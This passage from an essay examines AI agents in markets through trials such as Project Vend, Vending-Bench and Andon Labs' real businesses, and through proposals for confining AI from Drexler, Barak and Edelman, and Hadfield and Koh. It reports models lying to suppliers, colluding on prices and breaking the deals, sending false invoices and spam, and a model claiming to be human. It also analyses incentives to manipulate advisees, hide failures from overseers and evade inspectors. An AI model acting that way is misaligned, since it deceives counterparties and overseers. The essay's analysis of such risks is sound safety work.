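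Suppose the contract pays only if all three facts are Yes, and they are. The first trader knows that A is Yes, sees a one in four chance that the contract pays, and moves the price to £0.25. The second trader reasons that a No would have sent the price to zero, so A must be Yes. This trader knows that B is also Yes and moves the price to £0.50. The third trader reasons the same way and moves it to £1.

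Galanis used four versions of the problem:

| Level | The contract pays if | What each trader knows | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are Yes (all three are) | One fact | Almost £1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes (only two are) | One fact | Almost £1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes (they are) | One fact | £0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes (all three are) | Two facts | £0.50 |

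At the hardest level, the first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. The first two each see two Yeses, can't tell whether the remaining fact is also a Yes, and leave the price at £0.50. The third trader can then work out C. If C had been No, the second trader would have known that B was Yes, because the first trader would have sent the price to zero after seeing two Nos. The second trader would then have known that exactly two facts were Yes and pushed the price to £1. The price stayed at £0.50, so C must be Yes and the contract is worthless.

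The median market ended at £0.50, the price expected if no trader had worked out the answer. An April 2026 extension of the experiment used the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its markets did better at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but more ended near £0.50 and fewer ended at prices that strongly favoured the wrong answer. People have a similar limit, since most manage no more than about two steps of this kind of reasoning in experiments. Models have improved a lot since April, so their limit may have moved.

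Longer trading, public comments and instructions to think ahead had no significant effect on accuracy, and telling the traders what had worked in earlier markets did not improve it either. When the traders could post comments, they revealed much less than they had written in their private notes. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the game were about to end, even in games that ran for nine rounds. Galanis takes this as a sign that they were not planning across rounds.

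These markets required very little knowledge of the world, because only eight combinations of three facts mattered, but the traders needed to reason several steps deep about two other traders. The models failed at the hardest level, although Galanis notes that it is a version of a familiar logic puzzle about people with dirty faces and that the solution is almost certainly in their training data.

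More capable models earned more in these markets, but they earned less when their rivals were capable too. Galanis also cites a study of real hedge funds by Sheng and colleagues, in which funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% a year more than funds that didn't, after adjusting for risk. If the AI caused the difference, the study gives some support to the *advantage reading*, on which a broad model isn't necessary but helps an agent win. But funds that were already better may have been the first to adopt AI.

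### Trading for somebody else

In laboratory markets, experimenters give each trader a card stating what the good is worth to them. An agent that shops for a person has to find this out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. A separate Claude agent then traded for each employee, with a budget of $100 and no further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste very well but didn't know he owned that snowboard, which he could easily have told it.

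Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market. In two of them, it secretly gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more on average as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid an Opus agent $65 for a broken folding bicycle and a Haiku agent $38.

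Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its results. The participants hardly noticed the gap between the two models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. So an agent can be at a serious disadvantage in a market without its owner finding out. This removes one of the corrections Hayek relied on, because people can learn only from failures they notice.

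Agents of this kind already buy things for the public. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse buy through accounts that companies created for people. OpenAI and Google have been adding shopping features to ChatGPT and Gemini since 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). According to Galanis, the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to trade and make credit card purchases.

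When these agents misunderstand what their owners want, the mistakes can affect everyone else. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that such mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. For example, if a thousand shopping agents misjudge at random how much their owners like oat milk, the price will still be about right. But if they all favor the same brand by mistake, its price will rise although nobody likes it any more than before, and farmers and shops will respond as if people did.

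Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner, such as a spouse or an employee, on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited pool, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of its owner. When enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting two candidates in person than by relying on their clones. Buying copper is much easier, because a few specifications describe most of what the factory wants.

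### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version, which staff called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shopkeeper's stock list now showed what it had paid for each item, and it had new software for tracking customers and suppliers and a web browser for comparing suppliers' prices. It also had to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared, and Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. They made prices higher and waiting times longer, but also more realistic.

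Most of these changes gave the agent local knowledge that any human shopkeeper would have. A language model learns in training what tungsten is and roughly how people haggle, but it can use the price this shop paid for its cubes last Tuesday only if somebody records it where the model can read it.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and told it to be strict. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and gave out refunds and store credit instead. Anthropic concluded that the manager had the same weaknesses in judgment as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model. It also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

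One failure involved knowledge from outside the shop. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Both agents were keen, and Seymour suggested $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. Then another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The price of onions carries no information about that law, so an agent with only prices and stock levels would have made the same mistake. However, a lawyer's checklist or a colleague who knew the law would have been enough to prevent it, without a model of American politics.

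The shop also had forgiving customers. Anthropic's staff got tired of tricking it, so the company lent the system to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was financially ruined.

### A year of vending machines

A real shop can be run only once, so it is hard to know how much of its result is luck. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that built the office shop with Anthropic, also runs a repeatable simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, and stocks the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or switch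 the goods, deliveries come late, and trusted suppliers go out of business.

The average balance at the end of the year has risen quickly with newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of $15,515, and compares three other models with earlier ones from the same makers:

| Earlier model | Its average balance | Later model | Its average balance |
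|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that estimate. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always earn more. Running GPT-6 Sol for the year cost $104 in fees, while Astra cost $810 and earned only about $1,100 more.

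In successful runs, the model tends to work at a steady rate all year and to get good purchase prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Both are close to how Hayek's shipper succeeded, by knowing which ships were half empty. Neither obviously depends on knowing about interest rates or elections, but such knowledge couldn't help much in the simulation anyway, because its suppliers and customers exist only inside the program.

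Some models used less honest ways to buy cheaply. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models place their machines at the same location, so none of them is a price taker. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. To make a price agreement, a seller must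 predict what its rivals will do, as the wire supplier had to when it held back spools, but it needs no knowledge beyond the few sellers at its location.

### Real businesses in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs let its agents run real businesses with human staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of an agent that ran a café in the city and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

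The model could not learn about the stove from the price of eggs or from its training text, but the baristas knew about it because they worked in the kitchen. Fortune (2026) describes how, when a café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made an offer. An agent can therefore get local knowledge by hiring people, but it still has to ask them the right questions.

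Andon Labs also opened a store in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a newspaper's visitor found it without customers and losing money fast. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that went worse. Seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and after 72 hours none had any revenue. One sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs voided. Another collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Almost all the agents chose to spend most of their time idle.

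The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave three current models five businesses each. Under the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a card, and got no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales and had to deliver within 24 hours. They chose their own products, including phone calls from Santa, same-day funeral programs and energy reports for builders. All 15 businesses lost money.

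| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable sold steadily but spent heavily on advertising, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for a human-run business. At that rate, with the same spending, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698, and its five businesses together would have lost about $70 instead of $1,013. These estimates exclude the cost of serving the extra customers and running the models.

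Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money in that time. But the result contrasts with the simulation, in which an earlier version of Astra was the best vending machine operator that Andon Labs had tested. In the simulation, customers already existed and the product was obvious. In the real trial, an agent had to find out what strangers would pay for. A new firm can't learn from published prices, for example, how many people in one week want a funeral program printed the same day. Hayek called this part of competition discovery.

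### Knowledge from training

Even complete success in these trials would not have shown that local knowledge and prices are enough, because a language model brings broad knowledge from its training to any job. If it makes a profit, nobody can tell how much of that knowledge it used.

Some of the agents' failures in these trials came from gaps in local knowledge, which a broader model of the world would not have filled. The agents didn't know about the missing stove or the snowboard already in the owner's closet. The first shopkeeper didn't reliably keep track of what it had paid for its stock, and the bidding models couldn't tell which bugs they would be able to fix. We would expect such failures if the Hayekian reply were right about which knowledge matters, but also if broad knowledge were essential and all the models already had enough of it.

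Project Deal came closest to separating the two explanations, because the goods, the owners and their instructions stayed the same while the model changed. Opus did better than Haiku, but Opus both knows more and reasons better, so it is unclear which of these helped. Fradkin and Krishnan changed what the models knew about themselves, and Galanis changed what his traders knew about earlier markets. None of these experiments varied an agent's general knowledge while holding its reasoning ability and the market fixed.

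A cleaner test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one never sees text about politics, mining or finance. Both would then buy copper for similar factories for a year, with the same stock records, quotes and futures prices. If their bills were the same, the advantage reading would be much weaker for this kind of job. Researchers could also give two copies of one model the same purchasing job and let only one read the news. This would be cheaper but test only the value of current information, since both copies would keep everything they learned in training.

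Some evidence comes from programs that never read any text. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which pricing programs learned by trial and error, in repeated simulated markets, to keep their prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Such programs can have no concept of the product they price or the country where it is sold and still earn more than competition would normally allow.

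Skill may not be the reason, though. Abada and Lambin, whom Hadfield and Koh cite, suggest that such programs settle on high prices because they try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to explore brings prices back toward the competitive level. If so, their profits depend on rivals that explore as little as they do. A competitor that understood what the programs were doing could undercut them. It would need a good model of the other sellers' pricing, but would not have to know why the price of crude oil had changed.

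## Whether reliance on prices would limit what an AI system brings about

A pricing program at a German petrol station can raise what thousands of drivers pay while having little information beyond its own prices and its rivals'. An agent can therefore affect much more than it has information about. Debates about confining AI often confuse what a system knows with what it affects, and both with what it is trying to achieve.

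### Knowledge, aims and effects

Suppose the motor factory's AI buyer sees only stock levels, quotes and copper prices, and the factory judges it by the year's copper bill. The bill is $5 million, of which $250,000 is an import tariff. A lobbying firm offers to campaign against the tariff for a fee of $100,000, due only if the government abolishes it. The buyer compares the two figures and signs. It doesn't need to know how a parliament works, because the lobbyists do. If the campaign succeeds, importers across the country pay less, smelters that the tariff protected lose orders, and some of their workers lose their jobs.

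| System | What it knows | What it aims at | What its actions can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation program | Much of what people have written about | A good translation of one text | Readers of that text |
| Buyer that can only order copper | Stock, quotes and prices | A low copper bill this year | Its suppliers, slightly |
| Buyer that can sign any contract | Stock, quotes and prices | A low copper bill this year | Tariffs, smelters and their workers |

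The two buyers differ only in what the factory allows them to do. The claim that capable AI must model the whole world and the Hayekian reply are both about what information a system has, while most worries about AI are about what its actions affect.

If the Hayekian reply is right, it still removes one obstacle to confining AI. A company that insists on specialized systems will lose business to its rivals if general ones are much better. But in the earlier copper example, knowing why the price had jumped was worth only $750. At that cost, a company could refuse the broader model, or a government could forbid it, without much loss. (This inference is a reconstruction, like the reply itself.)

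Narrow knowledge might also limit an AI system, since a system with no model of its supervisors can't work out how to deceive them. This limits the plans it has to devise itself more than the services it can buy. Buying does leave a trace, because the system has to tell the people it hires, such as lobbyists, what it wants, and they can refuse or report it. But it may be able to divide a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent. In Hayek's tin example, tens of thousands of people change what they do though hardly any of them know the reason, and prices would coordinate them just as well if the reason were a bad one.

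### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contains the fullest proposal for building advanced AI out of limited parts. Eric Drexler, who had suggested with Mark Miller in 1988 that programs trade computing resources, calls the parts *services*. A service does a task, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, with limits on its results, resources and time. Together the services could do whatever a single general system could, because one of them would develop new services.

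His reasons for expecting a division of labor resemble Hayek's. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations depend little on one another, so people learn them separately and in parallel. Whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs to know only a little about each. A single system that did all this work would have to reproduce the same divisions inside itself, where nobody could see them.

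But Drexler's proposal restricts what the services aim at and does not depend on limiting their knowledge. A translation program gets better with knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and it still only turns one text into another. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for many tasks with clear limits. His proposal could therefore still work even if top performance required a model of nearly everything.

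A service needs something to keep it on its task, and Drexler argues that strong optimization can do this, just as a car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalize a system for the computing it uses and for its side effects, training tends to remove abilities that don't help with the task. This works only if the task itself has limits. "Lower the copper bill by any means" has none, so training for it would favor knowledge of tariffs.

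Drexler also addresses the worry that an AI adviser will manipulate the people it advises. Suppose the AI buyer only recommends plans to a purchasing manager, and one plan would save $40,000. The manager would accept an honest description of it half the time and an exaggerated one 90% of the time. If the system is scored on the savings it can expect to bring about, exaggerating raises its score from $20,000 to $36,000. Drexler would instead score advice by its result if the client follows it, so the score is $40,000 with either description. This removes the reason to oversell a plan, although the plan may still be bad. He concedes that competition could favor persuasive advisers anyway, because clients may prefer them.

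The AI researcher Richard Ngo's main objection, on his blog Thinking Complete (2019), was that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while combinations of weaker services are less able to compete with a unified agent. He thought narrow competence could achieve a lot, and that AI might replace most lawyers by imitating court documents, without understanding law as people do. But he thought the first strongly superhuman general AI would most likely be an open-ended, agent-like system.

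Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report raises other doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, so people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. Drexler would call a system that broad a service too. Agents may also be easier to train than services, for example by letting systems compete in a simulated world, and such training might naturally give them drives of their own. The review also questions whether thinking well can be separated from acting, since a good thinker chooses what to read and whom to ask.

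Developers have since built general models that write software, answer legal questions and run shops. Each is far broader than Drexler's typical service, although a company can still give each copy a limited task. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than one independent agent. Ngo's objection, which is about the strongest systems, is still open.

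### Plans with a short horizon

Another way to limit a system's aims is to limit how far ahead it plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that others can test before building it, from long-term ones, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. They accept that somebody may build a capable AI with long-term goals, but ask whether it would beat people helped by short-term AI systems. They imagine a contest between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a firm run entirely by AI.

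Barak and Edelman expect the AI-run firm to have little advantage, because the world is hard to predict. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but this advantage disappears over longer periods. If strategy is similar, extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which the men who went on to run large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. These scores are weak evidence about AI, because differences among people are a poor guide to systems far outside the human range.

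Barak and Edelman have a separate argument about training. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a run of actions, and each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward about 35% of the time when the run has 10 actions, and about 0.5% when it has 50. Developers therefore have reason to train on short tasks, and Barak and Edelman see no reason why a system trained that way would consistently develop long-term goals.

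Drexler reaches a related conclusion by considering the people in charge. They may have to let AI control trading or missile defense, where decisions must be made quickly, but they have time to make strategic choices themselves. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from.

One reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs only one case in which an elaborate plan gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such case. Another pointed out that scientists also have long-term programs, such as the one that led to the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes.

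The comparison with weather is also incomplete because a forecaster can't change the weather, while a business can reinvest its profits and become harder to dislodge. Suppose an AI-run company sells $10 million of copper wire a year in a market of $10 billion, and grows by 30% a year while the market grows by 3%. After twenty years it sells $1.9 billion a year, about a tenth of the market, and can move prices it once had to accept, even if it never planned more than a year ahead.

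It may also be hard to keep training limited to short tasks. Suppose the factory rewards its buyer every week and learns six months later that the buyer has been hiding late deliveries. The factory then trains it on what the records look like after six months. The buyer could pass by being honest or by planning further ahead to hide late deliveries for longer. Barak and Edelman accept that short training might accidentally produce long-term goals, but think preventing this is easier than giving the right goals to a system designed to have long-term ones. The factory has a strong reason to investigate because it bears much of the loss from its buyer's dishonesty, but it would have less reason if the losses fell on others.

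### Going around the market interface

An agent that relies on prices can still steer toward an outcome. It uses the price, among other facts, to predict which action will earn the most. If that action is fraud, collusion or lobbying, the price gives it no reason to limit itself to buying and selling.

Suppose a supplier offers the factory substandard wire with a false certificate. Using it would save $300,000, but the fine if caught is $2 million. The expected fine is $200,000 if inspectors catch one such case in ten and $400,000 if they catch one in five, so cheating gains $100,000 on average at the first rate and loses $100,000 at the second. A buyer that cares only about money and thinks both rates equally likely expects to break even. If it can find out the rate first, it will cheat only when the rate is one in ten, and will gain $50,000 on average.

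That is more than sixty times the $750 the buyer could gain by learning why copper had become expensive. The Hayekian reply covers decisions about how much to buy at a given price, but not what inspectors check, which officials are open to persuasion or how rivals would respond to a secret offer. An unscrupulous agent therefore has a much stronger reason to learn about the world than an honest one in the same job.

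The value of that knowledge also depends on the law. With a fine of $10 million, cheating would lose money at either rate, so knowing the rate would be worth nothing. Good enforcement can therefore make a narrow model competitive in cases where a broad one would earn more under weak enforcement.

Drexler makes an exception to his optimism for money-making agents. He warns that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they used broad understanding to maximize profit without constraints, and he finds open-ended money-maximizers "particularly difficult". In trials, AI sellers have lied to suppliers and proposed minimum prices to their rivals.

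He is more confident that people can prevent AI systems from colluding when they answer questions or check each other's work. Collusion is hard when there are many participants with different histories and roles, each makes a single decision that the others can't observe, and one defector can spoil the scheme. An engineer can arrange these conditions for a panel of AI critics. Sellers in a small market are in nearly the opposite position, because they are few, may be copies of the same model, and see each other's prices every day.

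Programs may be able to collude even when each seller decides only once. Suppose two sellers each choose between holding the price high and undercutting. If both hold, each earns $100, and if both undercut, each earns $50. If only one undercuts, it earns $150 and the other earns $20. Undercutting pays more whatever the other does, so both would normally do it. But suppose the sellers act through programs that can read each other's code, and each program holds the price if the other is identical and undercuts otherwise. Both sellers then earn $100. If one switches to a program that always undercuts, the other's program undercuts too, and each earns only $50. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Tennenholtz showing that programs can sustain cooperation in this way, and note that people can't commit themselves like this.

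### Results that nobody aims at

Some harm needs no bad intention or clever plan, as with the wire plant and the fishery. Very capable systems could make such harm worse. Slate Star Codex reports researcher Paul Christiano's worry that AI will be naturally better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profit, than at vaguer ones, such as giving readers something of real value. If so, as AI improves, it will help more with things that have a price than with things that don't.

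Narrow knowledge is a disadvantage here, because even an AI told to harm nobody can't protect a fishery it doesn't know about. Drexler suggests giving AI systems models of what people approve and disapprove of, learned from news, history, law and fiction. Such a model needs very broad knowledge. He adds that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. The model could predict that people would disapprove of poisoning a river, but something else would have to work out that waste would end up there.

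An economy can also move toward a result that no agent in it wants or represents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines make more than one copy each, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. Prices then fail to direct resources properly, and in every stable outcome the machines make only more machines and human consumption falls to zero.

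Suppose ordinary machines replace themselves exactly, mutants make 1.1 copies each, and one machine in a million is a mutant at the start. Mutants would be about 1.4% of all machines after 100 generations and more than 99% after 200. This assumes that people can't learn to recognize mutants, which is a strong assumption over 200 generations, but the mutants could spread without a plan or any knowledge of the economy.

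Hadfield and Koh cite research on a real, smaller-scale case, the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of value vanished in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. They expect errors to coincide more often when many firms use copies of the same agent.

Drexler objects to treating a collection of AI services as one agent with one goal, because the services can compete with or criticize each other and there is no standard way to combine their goals. This is a good reason not to expect a market of AI agents to have a plan. But the market could still cause harm without one, since no trading program had to aim at a crash for the 2010 crash to happen. Drexler accepts that connected services might develop risky behavior that nobody intended, and calls for research on when this happens.

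Splitting a job among many systems may not keep knowledge narrow. The essay *Entanglement* considers someone who wants chess advice without letting an AI see the game, and so asks the AI for a program that can give the advice. The program then receives the information about the game that was kept from the AI. If the worry was that an informed AI might work against its user, the program might do so on the AI's behalf.

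Suppose an AI at a factory's headquarters sees only weekly totals, while fifty other agents read the emails, watch the machines and talk to suppliers. If the fifty are copies of one model and pass along whatever headquarters asks for, the group knows as much as a single system would. *Entanglement* raises this doubt about dividing tasks as a safety measure, because pieces that somebody must fit back together may need the same information overall. Knowledge is more divided when the fifty are independent firms that exchange only orders and prices, since no firm then receives what the others know. Even then, the division does not limit the harm that the firms do together.

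### What institutions assume about their users

Law and reputation help keep people dealing with one another through the market. Hadfield and Koh point out that these institutions "were built by and for human agents" and rest on several assumptions that fail for AI systems.

Courts have to know whom they are dealing with. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system of identity. A government could require each agent to have a registered person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for what they could not foresee or control, and it usually limits an employer's liability to acts within the authority it gave. An owner who tells an agent only to "go make $1 million" gives it very wide authority and may be able to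 foresee very little of what it will do.

The alternative is to make the agent itself liable in court, as corporations are. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. In the example of the false certificate, a $10 million fine deters a factory that can pay it. But suppose an independent agent with $50,000 in assets makes the $300,000 by fraud. If inspectors catch one case in ten and the court takes everything the agent has, its expected loss is 10% of $350,000, or $35,000. A larger fine would not change this, because the agent has nothing more to lose, but requiring it to post a deposit or carry insurance would.

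Reputation encourages traders to behave well when future partners can check their records, but AI agents might be able to erase or fake those records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down when players who can manipulate their records live for a long time but sometimes survives when they live for a medium time. Keeping every record forever isn't obviously right, since an agent might have broken one contract by accident, and erasing some records can help cooperation.

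Contracts also rely on people to fill gaps with shared ideas of what is fair, because real contracts don't cover every case. Haupt and colleagues, whom Hadfield and Koh cite, found that AI systems that learn by trial and error cooperate better when they can make formal contracts with each other. But it is an open question whether AI agents would fill the gaps as people expect.

Markets also rely on human limits to keep most firms too small to move prices. People pass on information slowly, and most would rather not work, so large firms are hard to run. Hadfield and Koh think these obstacles may not apply to AI. They cite a model in which falling costs of organization lead an economy to switch suddenly from many specialized firms to a few operating across many industries. Such firms would have to know about all those industries, and the local knowledge Hayek described would be under one owner.

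Some of these assumptions still hold. An AI agent that shops or trades through its owner's account is using the identity, money and credit history of someone who can be taken to court. The assumptions become weaker as owners give broader instructions and check less of what their agents do. Regulators face a related difficulty. They can judge a car by testing it, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging a leading AI model also requires access to its data and training methods, which companies keep secret.

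Governments could restrict what agents can do instead of relying on what agents know or want. Hadfield and Koh suggest licenses for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and rules that allow some agents to deal only through approved platforms, where others can monitor them. They also ask whether some agents might be too dangerous to admit to markets. If the factory's buyer could act only through an approved copper exchange, it could not hire the lobbying firm, but it could still suggest that the purchasing manager do so.
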